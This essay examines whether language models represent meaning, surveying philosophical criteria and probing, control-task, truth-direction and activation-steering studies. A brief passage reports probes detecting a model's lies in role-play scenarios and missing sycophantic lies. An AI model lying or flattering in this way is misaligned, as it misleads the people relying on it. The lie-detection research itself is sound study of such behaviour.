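In *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, Titus (2024) sets a standard similar to Grzankowski's but doubts that language models meet it. Under her Functioning Criterion, a system has semantic understanding only if the semantic relationships among its states causally explain how it functions. She allows that the vehicles may ultimately be the only causes, provided that their content explains why the system works as it does. She also distinguishes carrying information from having the function of carrying it, which is close to Dretske's distinction between an indicator and a representation.

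Titus discusses models that learn from which words occur together, ranging from early programs such as Word2Vec to ChatGPT. People use words meaningfully, so patterns of co-occurrence correlate strongly with meaning. A model that tracked only these patterns would still produce a lot of sensible text. Titus calls this explanation of the models' behaviour the Statistical Hypothesis. She prefers it to the Semantic Hypothesis, the idea that the models have some form of semantic understanding, because it explains the same behaviour more simply.

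Word2Vec gives each word a vector. The difference between the vectors for "Switzerland" and "Swiss" is similar to the difference between those for "Cambodia" and "Cambodian", so simple arithmetic can complete the analogy. Titus cites results in which one version of the program solved 64% of grammatical analogies like this one and 24% of those that depended more directly on meaning, such as "brother is to sister as grandson is to what?" Another version solved 59% and 55%. Titus agrees that the vectors carry information about nationality, but she thinks the similar positions that the two pairs of words occupy in text are enough to explain the successes.

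Titus's other main example comes from a psychology experiment in which people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. They tend to judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Bhatia found that three word-vector models similarly placed the description of Linda closer to "feminist bank teller" than to "bank teller". Titus replies that descriptions like Linda's tend to occur near the word "feminist", so the models could produce this result without any sensitivity to what a feminist is.

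This is convincing for Word2Vec, but less so for a large language model, which has to compress the statistics of long passages. Keeping track of what a passage describes might be a good way to do that. Titus calls this the most interesting reply. She examines a study in which Geiger and colleagues explained the workings of the model BERT in terms of semantic variables, then altered its internal states to test the explanation. She objects that they needed to rule out a rival explanation based on word statistics. They had also trained BERT on labelled examples that taught it the kind of structure they were looking for, so the result is weak evidence about what models learn from prediction alone. She does not claim to have shown that models lack semantic understanding.

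An experiment with colours shows how hard it can be to rule out the rival explanation. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes how Patel and Pavlick gave a model 60 examples of colour codes with their names, then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The correct name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the researchers had paired codes and names at random. They then rotated all the colours, which changed every pairing but preserved the relations between them. The model scored 36%, although it was unlikely to have seen the new pairings before.

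Yetman takes this as evidence that the model had learned the structure of colour space. It is strong evidence that the model hadn't just memorised pairings. But as Williams points out, the ways people use colour words may have a structure that mirrors the colours' own. A model could do just as well by relying on the structure of word use.

Titus is therefore right to ask for a comparison between explanations, but "word statistics" is too vague to be a useful alternative until someone says which statistics. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) gives the example of a program that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs, and might conform equally well to a rule about ears and a rule about pupils. As with the sentences about the dog and the man, we need cases where the two rules give different answers.

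### Does the past explain today's answer?

Even if training recruited a state because of what it indicated, someone could object that this explains only why the state is connected to the output, not why the model produces that output on a particular occasion. When a thermostat turns on a boiler, its bent metal strip closes the circuit whatever the engineer was thinking when they wired it. Similarly, a finished model's weights and input determine its output, regardless of how the weights came about.

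Dretske answers that behaviour is the whole process of S causing A, so explaining why S causes A explains the behaviour. This won't satisfy someone who wanted an explanation of A itself. Grzankowski offers another reply, based on the philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation. According to Woodward, a good explanation shows why one thing happened instead of another, which involves saying what would have happened if things had been different.

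This test distinguishes the soprano from the thermostat. If her word had meant something else, the glass would still have shattered. But if the strip's shape had not indicated the temperature, the engineer would not have connected it to the boiler, and the boiler would not have come on this evening. Grzankowski suggests that structuring causes may therefore not be very different from other causes. He also cites Michael Rescorla's *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation* (2012), which uses a theory of this kind to argue that content can make a causal difference to computation. Rescorla rejects the common view that digital computation is just the manipulation of symbols according to their form.

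Woodward's test seems to give content a place in explaining the output, but content made its difference in the past. If someone holds a candle under the thermostat today, the strip stops indicating the room's temperature but still controls the boiler as before. Likewise, Williams's model keeps answering "Warsaw" after the capital has moved.

Overwriting an activation in a finished model can show that it affects the answer, but not that training gave it this role because of what it indicated. To test that, a researcher could train a second model on altered text in which the activation's usual cue no longer occurs with the condition the activation indicates, and see whether the model still learns to rely on the cue. This is practical for small models but extremely expensive for the largest ones. For those, the argument that training selected the activation for what it indicates will usually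 have to rest on what we know about the training procedure and on how well the activation's effects fit the condition.

### Criteria based on a state's present role

Yetman claims that an internal state R represents something, z, if R carries information about z, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to z, and R plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour. Yetman doesn't include selection among these conditions, and takes no position on whether they are necessary.

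Yetman measures information with a standard formula:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X) is our average uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know Y. In the four sentences about the dog and the man, the victim is the man in two and the dog in two, so the uncertainty about the victim is one bit. A state that always matched the victim would carry that whole bit. A state that tracked the last noun would carry none, because it would match the victim in only two of the four sentences. But how much information a state seems to carry can depend entirely on the choice of sentences. If a researcher tested only the two active sentences, the last noun would always be the victim, and the same state would carry the full bit.

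Yetman's condition requires only that the information be greater than zero, so the other conditions have to rule out most of what isn't representation. Yetman illustrates them with a map of Toronto. Someone who uses the map to find their way exploits its information about the streets, while someone who uses it to soak up spilled milk does not. The map also carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nothing its owner does with it relates to ink. A map should also help with journeys between any two points in the city, which is why Yetman asks for robust behaviour and not just success at one task.

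Williams's criteria also concern what a state does, but they apply to relations among states. For example, the distances between a model's activations for different cities might match the distances between the cities. Williams asks whether the model's processing is sensitive to the relations between its activations, and whether their match with the world helps explain the model's success. The colours of someone's neurons could happen to match a pattern in their surroundings, but nothing in the brain responds to those colours. Relations in a frog's brain could match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain used those relations, that match would not explain how the frog catches flies.

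Beckmann and Queloz present Yetman and Williams as offering much the same criteria, but Yetman and Williams disagree about the role of history. Williams's account needs a model's training to determine what counts as success, while the swamp model could meet Yetman's conditions. For an ordinary trained model, this difference may not affect whether a state is a representation, but it can affect when we say the state is mistaken.

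Yetman also drops a condition from Jacqueline Harding's earlier account, that a representation must be able to misrepresent. Yetman argues that a representation's accuracy doesn't determine success by itself. Someone who reads an accurate map with the compass reversed will reliably get lost, and a map that is right only about the highways will serve a driver who stays on them. These examples support Yetman's claim, but they don't show that something could be a representation without being capable of error, and the highway map is in fact wrong about the other streets.

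A problem raised by Jerry Fodor, and described by Landau and Keren, gives a good reason to keep Harding's condition. Suppose a state that usually occurs when we see a dog also occurs when we see a horse in poor light. If the state means whatever causes it, then it means "dog, or horse in poor light", and it correctly represented the horse. An account that can't describe this as a mistake hasn't explained what the state represents.

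### Four conditions for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein ask more specifically when an internal state of a model counts as a representation of truth that works like a belief. We can find out what people believe by offering them bets. A model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money, but we can examine its internal states in much more detail than a person's. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, which a state can satisfy to varying degrees.

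Accuracy requires that what we read from the state be mostly true on subjects we expect the model to know. Accuracy is not enough, because other properties, such as being easy to verify online, can coincide with truth in the test sentences. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined a probe, a small classifier that other researchers had trained to read truth from a model's activations. It was more than 80% accurate on common facts, but its training sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein tested it on sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some further training on negated sentences.

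Coherence requires the state to respect logic and to stay the same when only the wording changes. For example, it should be the same for "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup." This is the condition most closely connected to semantic sensitivity, and we can test it without knowing where the cup is. But many properties other than truth also meet this condition, such as being true in some fictional world.

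Uniformity requires the state to work the same way across different subjects, from cities to numbers. Some evidence against uniformity comes from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction in a model's activation space that separated true from false statements could differ between positive and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein say that uniformity is partly a practical requirement, since we couldn't make much use of a representation we had to find again for every sentence. A model that tracked meaning piecemeal could still be semantically sensitive, so uniformity seems better suited to judging how far a finding extends.

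To use a state, a model must rely on it when working out what to say. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If we pushed its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model then recommended the newspaper, this would be evidence that it had been using the state. They warn that testing for use is harder with beliefs than with grammar, because what someone does with a belief depends on their goals, and they can use the same true belief to inform people or to deceive them.

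### What to check

The accounts differ on which conditions are necessary, but together they suggest five questions to ask about a candidate representation. Suppose the candidate is an activation that seems to stand for the victim of a bite.

1. Does it track the condition? The activation should differ according to who the victim is, including in sentences where the victim is not the last noun or the usual victim.
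2. Does it follow meaning across wordings? It should be similar for "The dog bit the man" and "The man was bitten by the dog", and different for "The man bit the dog".
3. Does the model use it? Changing the activation from man to dog should change the model's answer about who needs a bandage, along with other answers that depend on the victim, and leave unrelated answers alone.
4. Did training select it for that use? The best evidence would come from watching the activation acquire its role during training, or from training another model on altered text. Without either, we can at least ask whether tracking the victim would have reduced the errors that training penalised.
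5. Can it be wrong? There should be sentences for which the activation stands for the dog although the victim is the man. If the model then says that the dog needs a bandage, we can explain its mistake by what the activation represents. If it still gives the right answer, it must be getting the answer from somewhere else.

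## Probing for what the text describes

A researcher can train a probe to test whether a model represents who was bitten. She labels each sentence with who was bitten, so "The dog bit the man" and "The man was bitten by the dog" both get the label "man". She then runs the sentences through the model, records the activation at one layer and position (for example, at the full stop), and trains the probe to predict the label from that activation alone, keeping the model's weights fixed. Finally, she tests the probe on new sentences, preferably with different nouns and verbs.

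The simplest kind of probe is linear. It computes

sign(w·x + b)

where x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. To get w·x, we multiply each number in x by the matching weight and add up the results. A positive total means "man" and a negative one means "dog". Training consists of finding values of w and b that give the right signs.

Suppose, for illustration, that an activation has only two numbers, and that training has settled on w = (2, −1) and b = −1.

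| Sentence | Activation x | w·x + b | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog bit the man. | (2, 1) | 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 | man |
| The man was bitten by the dog. | (3, 4) | 6 − 4 − 1 = 1 | man |
| The man bit the dog. | (1, 3) | 2 − 3 − 1 = −2 | dog |
| The dog was bitten by the man. | (2, 5) | 4 − 5 − 1 = −2 | dog |

Neither number identifies the victim by itself. The first is 2 in both the top and bottom rows, and no cut-off on the second separates the rows where the victim is a man from those where it is a dog. The probe has to combine the two numbers, which is why researchers speak of a direction in activation space. If the new sentence "It was the man that the dog bit" produced the activation (4, 5), the probe would compute 8 − 5 − 1 = 2 and correctly output "man".

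The new sentences matter because a linear probe's score on its training sentences means very little. With 768 numbers per activation, as in GPT-2 Small, the probe can usually fit any labels on up to 769 sentences, even random ones.

### Did the probe do the work?

A high score on new sentences is better evidence, but still weak. The activation might record only the words and their order, and a powerful probe could learn from the labelled examples how English passives work. We would then be crediting the language model with what the probe had learned. The probe might also be relying on something that merely correlates with the right answer, such as which noun came last.

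The standard check on the first problem comes from Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using 45 tags such as "singular noun". For a control task, they assigned each word one of the same 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as a verb. Nothing ELMo learned about grammar could help with this task, so a probe could succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

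Two of their probes did almost equally well on the real task. One was linear, and the other was a small neural network with one intermediate layer of 1,000 units:

- Linear probe: 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0
- Neural network probe: 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5

The second probe could memorise arbitrary tags for nearly all the words, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo. When Hewitt and Liang cut its intermediate layer to 10 units, the probe still scored 97.2% on the real task but only 80.6% on the control, for a selectivity of 16.6. They also ran a linear probe on a network that combined ELMo's basic word vectors using random, untrained weights. It scored 96.3%, so most of the original 97.2% did not depend on anything ELMo had learned about context.

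Other researchers have questioned whether the control is fair. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, while in the control task it always has the same tag. The best strategy for the control is simply to memorise each word's tag, which may be very different from what the real task requires. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity seemed to rank methods wrongly. A method that probes a model by prompting it reached 74.48% on the control task, which would have made it the least selective method tested, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that activations can't help with random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels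 to someone who has the activations. This measure reflects both the final accuracy and the effort needed to extract the labels.

These are reasons not to treat selectivity as a precise measurement, but a large gap like the one between 26.0 and 4.5 is still informative. A more serious limitation is that selectivity does little to rule out a probe that reads a correlate of the property instead of the property itself. If all our sentences were active, a probe that read off the last noun would always name the victim correctly and would do badly on random labels, so it would be highly selective even though it only identified the last noun. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore seems to go too far in saying that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the property.

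### A model trained on robot programs

Random labels are a poor control when the probe might be following rules instead of memorising. Jin and Rinard (2023) designed a control for this case in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on 500,000 short programs for a robot on an 8-by-8 grid. The five commands were to move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Before each program, the training text showed five starting grids and the grids the program turned them into, but none of the steps in between.

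Jin and Rinard tested whether the model's activations tracked those missing steps. As the model wrote a program, they ran the partial program on the starting grids. They trained probes on the model's activations to predict three facts about the robot: which way it was facing, how far it was from its starting point, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. They combined the three accuracies into one score.

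They also tracked the probes' scores through training. In the first half of training, the model wrote repetitive programs, and about 10% of them did what the example grids required. In the third quarter, its programs became more varied, but only about 25% were correct. In the last quarter, the share of correct programs rose to over 90%. The probes' scores were lowest in the third quarter, then rose as the model wrote more correct programs. At the end of training, a linear probe scored 63.2%, and neural network probes with one and two intermediate layers scored 79.1% and 82.3%.

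The early scores show that a probe can be misleading. About a fifth of the way through training, the model responded to every task by writing "pick up a marker" nine times. This command doesn't move the robot, so a probe could score well by learning a few trivial facts about one useless program.

To separate the model's contribution from the probe's, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands meant. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swapped meanings. In another, which they called adversarial, every command got a different meaning, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward and "move" turned it left. They left the model's programs and activations unchanged, worked out where the robot would have been under the new meanings, and trained new probes to predict that. If the activations held only the starting grids and a list of commands, and the probe worked out where the robot was,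 a new probe should learn the new meanings about as easily as the old ones.

| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | Adversarial meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One intermediate layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two intermediate layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did worse on the new meanings. The misleading early advantage also disappeared, since probes on the half-trained model did equally well with left and right swapped. Jin and Rinard conclude that the activations contain more than a record of the text, and that some of the meaning is in the model.

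I find this fairly convincing, 

though the size of the effect is hard to interpret. The best probe lost only 1.7 points when left and right swapped. This may be because a model that tracks the real robot makes it easy to work out the path of a mirror-image one, so we would expect a small loss even if the model did all the work. The adversarial meanings give a clearer contrast, but they may also be harder in themselves, because four of the five commands now turn the robot instead of two. The text also includes the final grids, which fit only the original meanings and may have given the original probes some help.

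The result bears on Bender and Koller's argument about the octopus. They allowed that a system might learn what programs mean from programs paired with tests, but only if its developers equipped it to interpret the tests. Nobody equipped this model to do that, and it learned only by predicting the next token. But its training text included the grids, so it had much more information than an octopus that sees only programs.

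The study dates from May 2023 and appeared at a major machine learning conference in 2024. Its model was small and built for the study, so the results show what next-token training can produce but not what any particular chatbot contains. Researchers have continued to design controls for specific shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well from an activation's position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes still beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores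 1.

### Truth and the word "not"

Probes for truth have repeatedly run into the problem of correlates. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argued that a model needs some internal notion of whether a sentence is true to predict what comes next. After "The sun orbits the Earth", for example, a text is more likely to go on to say that this is an old misconception. They collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements, then trained a neural network probe on five topics at a time and tested it on the sixth. Its accuracy averaged between 71% and 83%, depending on the language model.

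Testing on a new topic rules out a probe that has only learned facts about cities. But hardly any statements in any of the six topics contained "not". *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) rebuilt this probe for a larger model, and that version failed on negated sentences, as described earlier. Before any training on negations, it got only 37% to 41% of negated scientific facts right, depending on the layer.

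A score below 50% is more revealing than one at 50%, because it suggests that the probe relied on something that tends to give the wrong answer for negated sentences. It may, for example, have relied on how closely the things mentioned are associated. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", but only the first sentence is true.

A probe trained without labels can also learn something other than truth. A method called contrast-consistent search pairs each statement with its negation and trains a probe to give one a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0. The probe can do this by detecting which statement is true, or by detecting which one contains "not". When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method, the probe at one layer gave statements without "not" an average probability of 0.990 and negated ones an average of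 0.012, but it classified statements as true or false with only 57% accuracy.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, chose their training sentences to separate truth from such correlates. They trained some probes on statements together with their opposites, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". In models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, probes trained on these comparisons were over 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. Number comparisons and Spanish vocabulary have so little in common that it is hard to think of a shortcut that would work for both.

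Marks and Tegmark also tested whether their probes were only detecting how probable a text was. The 70-billion-parameter model tended to give true statements about Spanish words a higher probability than false ones (a correlation of 0.95), but with negated statements the relation reversed (−0.89). After "The city of Paris is not in", it gave "France" the highest probability of any country. They trained other probes to distinguish likely from unlikely text. These probes were good at telling true statements from false ones on datasets where true statements were more probable, but did worse than chance on some of the datasets where they weren't. Probability alone therefore doesn't explain the success of the truth probes.

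*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the published probes with a classifier that sees only the wording. When trained on the number comparisons and tested on the Spanish words, the classifier scored 0.49 and the probes scored 0.97 for both models. The probes did much worse when they were trained only on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than", scoring 0.07 for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 for the larger one. The wording classifier scored 0.00 on that test, presumably because the numbers that make one kind of statement true make the other false.

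Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the trouble with negation using two directions instead of one. They approximate the activation for a statement as

a = μ + τt<sub>G</sub> + τpt<sub>P</sub>

Here μ is the average activation for statements of that kind on that topic, τ is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and p is +1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction t<sub>G</sub> always points from false to true, while t<sub>P</sub> points from false to true in ordinary statements and from true to false in negated ones.

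We can use this to see what happens to a probe that has never met a negation. Once we subtract μ, true ordinary statements lie at t<sub>G</sub> + t<sub>P</sub> and false ones at the opposite point, so a natural choice for the probe's weights is w = t<sub>G</sub> + t<sub>P</sub>. A true negated statement lies at t<sub>G</sub> − t<sub>P</sub>, and the probe gives it the score

(t<sub>G</sub> + t<sub>P</sub>)·(t<sub>G</sub> − t<sub>P</sub>) = |t<sub>G</sub>|² − |t<sub>P</sub>|²

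If t<sub>P</sub> is longer than t<sub>G</sub>, the score is negative, and the probe classifies true negated statements as false. If t<sub>G</sub> is longer, the probe classifies them correctly. Real activations are messier, but *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports a pattern that fits. Probes trained on simple statements without "not" were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. They misclassified almost all negated statements in layers 4 to 10, but handled them well in the middle layers. The same probing method could therefore seem to find truth or its opposite, depending on the layer.

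Training on both ordinary and negated statements lets a probe isolate t<sub>G</sub>. The method Bürger and colleagues built this way was 94% accurate on new topics and 75% accurate on statements with "and" or "or", which were also new to it. They then put a model in role-playing scenarios, such as selling a house with hidden termites. The method distinguished the model's clear lies from its clear truthful replies about 95% of the time, but there were only 104 of these replies, all from one model.

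A probe's output can differ from the truth in other ways besides negation. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) finds that probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked well on the other four, but missed sycophantic lies, in which a model tells people what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them, so some direction covers them all. But training on every kind leaves no new kind to test the probe on.

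Some correlates of truth may be impossible to remove with better training sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that we can only label a statement correctly if we know whether it is true, so most statements we label true will also be widely believed or easy to verify. Marks and Tegmark accept that they can't separate truth from common belief using their simple, uncontroversial statements. Popular misconceptions would help, provided the model represents them as false.

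### Relations between words

A probe can also look for how two meanings are related. In March 2026, Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, probed three models for four relations: same meaning ("happy" and "joyful"), opposite meaning ("happy" and "sad"), more general ("dog" to "animal") and more specific ("dog" to "beagle"). They took 1,000 pairs of words for each relation from WordNet, a dictionary-like database, and added 1,000 unrelated pairs. They put the pairs into neutral sentences such as "Consider A and B together", and made sure that no word appeared in both training and testing. These are the linear probes' accuracies at the best layer, where guessing among the five options would average 20%:

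| Relation | Pythia (70 million parameters) | GPT-2 (124 million) | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite meaning | 68% | 73% | 98% |
| More specific | 58% | 64% | 84% |
| More general | 54% | 56% | 75% |
| Same meaning | 49% | 54% | 74% |

Opposites such as "happy" and "sad" occur in very similar contexts, so a model that tracked only shared contexts might treat them as near-synonyms. A standard measure of overall similarity between the models' activations barely distinguished synonyms from opposites. The probe could still separate them, so the difference lay in particular directions that the overall measure obscured.

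The larger model, Llama, did less well when Diera and Scherp reversed the order of the words in each pair and changed the correct answer to match (if A is more general than B, then B is more specific than A). Accuracy fell from 88% to 81% on pairs that were originally "more general" and from 89% to 65% on pairs that were originally "more specific", but stayed at 91% on unrelated pairs. So the probe seems to have relied partly on which words were present rather than on how they were related. Some of this may be due to the method, which averaged the activations over the whole sentence and could have blurred the order of the words.

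The probe's accuracy also depended on the sentence around the words. When that sentence was changed to "A occurs with B", accuracy averaged over Llama's layers fell from 72% to 47%, although the best layer still reached 92%. The information still seems to be present, but the probe could no longer detect it reliably in many layers.

Diera and Scherp also used sparse autoencoders to choose which features to change in Llama's activations. They then had the probe classify each pair of words as one of the four relations. When they added features linked to opposites to the activations for unrelated words, the share of pairs that the probe classed as opposites rose by 79 percentage points. But they measured only the probe's answers and not the model's next words, so the model might not have used those features.

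## Comparing inputs that share a meaning but not a wording

To train a probe, a researcher has to first choose a property and label every example for it. Without labels, she can give the model two inputs that express the same meaning in different forms and check whether its activations become similar. She might pair "The dog bit the man" with its passive version, its Chinese translation or a photograph of the event. Since she trains no classifier, she doesn't have to worry that a classifier learned the property itself instead of detecting it in the model's activations.

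Researchers usually measure the similarity of two activations by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(x, y) = x·y / (|x||y|)

Here x·y is the sum of the products of numbers in matching positions, as in a linear probe, and |x| is the length of x, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The cosine is 1 when the activations point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Doubling every number in an activation doesn't change the cosine.

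Suppose, for illustration, that activations have three numbers. All four below have length 7, so we divide each x·y by 49.

| Sentence | Activation | Cosine with the first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The dog bit the man. | (6, 3, 2) | 1 |
| The man was bitten by the dog. | (6, 2, 3) | 48/49 = 0.98 |
| The man bit the dog. | (3, 6, 2) | 40/49 = 0.82 |
| The library closes at noon. | (2, 3, 6) | 33/49 = 0.67 |

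The score of 0.98 means little by itself, because even the sentence about the library scores 0.67. Activations from the same layer are often similar whatever the input, so we need to compare the matched pair with a mismatched one. The choice of mismatched pair matters a great deal. The passive version scores 0.31 higher than the library sentence, but a layer that represented only the topic of dogs and biting would produce a similar gap. "The man bit the dog" has the same topic and the same words as the first sentence, so the passive version's smaller lead of 0.16 over it is much better evidence that the layer represents meaning.

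### Translations, sums and pictures

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) made such comparisons across languages and other kinds of input in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*. They took the name from a theory of the human brain in which one region combines meanings that arrive through sight, hearing and language. They hypothesized that a model's early layers map different kinds of input into a shared space, its middle layers work in that space, and its last layers turn the result back into the required form.

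One study ran 5,260 pairs of matching English and Chinese sentences, taken from professional translations, through four models. Llama-2 and Llama-3 were trained mostly on English, Baichuan-2 mostly on Chinese, and BLOOM on a more even mix of languages. At each layer, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between the representations of a sentence and its translation, then subtracted the average for mismatched pairs. Translations were more similar than mismatched pairs, most clearly in the middle layers, and this held for BLOOM as well.

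However, the mismatched sentences were chosen at random. A sentence about a bank merger shares a topic with its translation but usually not with a random sentence, so the result could have been the same if the middle layers represented only the topic. The same problem applies to the tests in which images were closer to their own captions than to others, and sounds to their own labels.

Arithmetic gives a somewhat stricter test. The activations for "5+3" and "five plus three" were similar, as expected, since a digit and its name have similar vectors to begin with. The activations for "5+3" were also closer to those for "two plus six" than to those for expressions with a different value. Topic can't explain this difference because all of these expressions are sums, but number size might, since sums with the same value tend to use numbers of similar size.

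The strictest test used a formal notation that records who did what. For "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake", it lists Eleanor as the agent and Evelyn as the recipient. Wu and colleagues took 2,233 sentences with two names and made a wrong version of each notation by swapping the names, which left the words and the topic the same. The sentences were still closer to the correct notation than to the wrong one, even after the researchers shuffled its parts. BLOOM, arguably the weakest model, did little better than chance.

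Grammatical construction may affect activations more than meaning does, with meaning still having some effect. This could explain both this result and the experiment by Denning and colleagues described earlier, in which overall similarity followed construction and not who did what to whom. In that experiment, the sentence with the roles swapped kept the original's construction and the one with the same meaning did not, so one matched the original in form and the other in meaning. The correct and incorrect notations have the same form, so even a slight effect of meaning could distinguish them.

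### Reading the middle layers through the vocabulary

The logit lens takes the step that turns a model's last activation into token probabilities and applies it to an activation from an earlier layer. This shows which tokens the earlier activation is closest to, and requires no training.

Wu and colleagues used the logit lens on Llama-3 with 1,000 passages of Chinese from Wikipedia. In the early layers, it predicted neither the next Chinese word nor its English translation better than chance. After layer 17, it gave the English word a higher probability than the Chinese one until layer 31, near the end of the model. In Baichuan-2, the middle layers were closer to Chinese even when the text was English. BLOOM's representations were not clearly closer to either language, and the tokens closest to them were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning.

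Code and images gave similar results. When Llama-2 processed a comma in a Python list such as "[1.0, 2.0,", its middle-layer representations were closer to the English word "and" than to the next item in the list. When another model, LLaVA, was given a plain red, green, blue or black image, the closest token in some middle layers was the name of the colour more than 20% of the time.

The researchers then changed activations to test whether the shared space affected what the models wrote. While Llama-3 was continuing Spanish or Chinese text, they added a multiple of the difference between the activations for "Good" and "Bad". The English words shifted the tone about as effectively as their Spanish or Chinese equivalents. In another experiment, they pushed a model that was about to complete "4=1+3" away from "three" and towards "two". At the strongest settings, it wrote "4=1+2+1" more than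 90% of the time. The final "+1" is less impressive, because the model had already written "4=1+2" and only needed to complete the sum.

In a test with sounds, researchers played a model an animal noise and asked whether the animal was a mammal. When they pushed the activations from the English name of a mammal towards the name of an animal that isn't one, the model became more likely to answer "No". This is harder to explain as the model just repeating a word the researchers had pushed in, because the name itself was not an acceptable answer. The change must have affected how the model answered the question. The next section covers the pitfalls of interventions.

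### A shared space that leans towards English

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) dispute that the shared space is neutral between languages. They had four models write 720 sentences each and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in earlier layers. When Llama-3.1 wrote in French about a boat on a calm lake, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English first, but grammatical words such as "du" and "le" did not. In Mandarin, the share of words that appeared in English first ranged from 41% in Aya-23, the model trained on the most languages, to 71% in Gemma-2, which was trained mainly on English.

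They also steered the models towards particular topics, such as animals. English steering vectors worked better than vectors made in any other language, including the one the model was writing in. They argue that the source language would make little difference if the space were universal. Still, the languages shared much of their representation. Blending a model's activations for "the capital of Canada" in English and Dutch had very little effect on accuracy. It mainly changed the language of the answer, with some preference for English.

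A model that leans towards English can still be semantically sensitive, since it could use English-like states because of what they mean. The leaning does limit what translations can show. If a model turned "lac" into something like the English word "lake" and worked with that, its states would converge across languages, but we wouldn't yet know whether it processed the English by its meaning or its form. A later section helps with this question by tracing a computation that several languages share. We can also look for convergence within one language.

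### Separating meaning from phrasing

In May 2026, Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, tried to isolate the part of an activation that stays the same when only the phrasing changes. They built 1,400 groups of English sentences, each around one question or request. Every group had 20 paraphrases and 20 sentences with a different meaning, half of which kept the topic. For "What is the official language of France?", for example:

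- a paraphrase was "Which language holds official status in France?";
- a change within the topic was "What is the national currency of France?";
- a change of topic was "What is the longest river in South America?"

They ran the sentences through nine models with between 4 and 16 billion parameters and recorded the activation at the last token. For each group, they used half of the variants to find directions along which changes of meaning moved the activation a lot and paraphrases moved it very little. Leaving out a small correction for numerical stability, they scored a direction v by the ratio

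λ(v) = average of (v·Δ<sub>change</sub>)² / average of (v·Δ<sub>same</sub>)²

where Δ<sub>change</sub> is the difference between the activation for a sentence with a changed meaning and the activation for the original, and Δ<sub>same</sub> is the corresponding difference for a paraphrase. If changes of meaning typically moved the activation 3 units along v and paraphrases moved it 0.5 units, the ratio would be 9/0.25 = 36. The directions with the highest ratios make up what the researchers call the invariant part of the activation. The strongest of them mostly appeared in the middle and later layers.

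They then used the other half of the variants for a swap. They ran a model on the original sentence, replaced the invariant part of its activation with the invariant part from another sentence, left the rest alone, and let the remaining layers run. They also did the reverse, replacing the rest and keeping the invariant part. They measured the effect on the model's next-token probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the probabilities don't change and grows as they move apart. These are the ranges across the nine models:

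| Source of the replacement | Invariant part replaced | Rest replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.034–0.052 | 0.118–0.149 |
| Changed meaning, same group | 0.337–0.427 | 0.109–0.138 |
| Different group | 0.974–0.991 | 0.014–0.105 |

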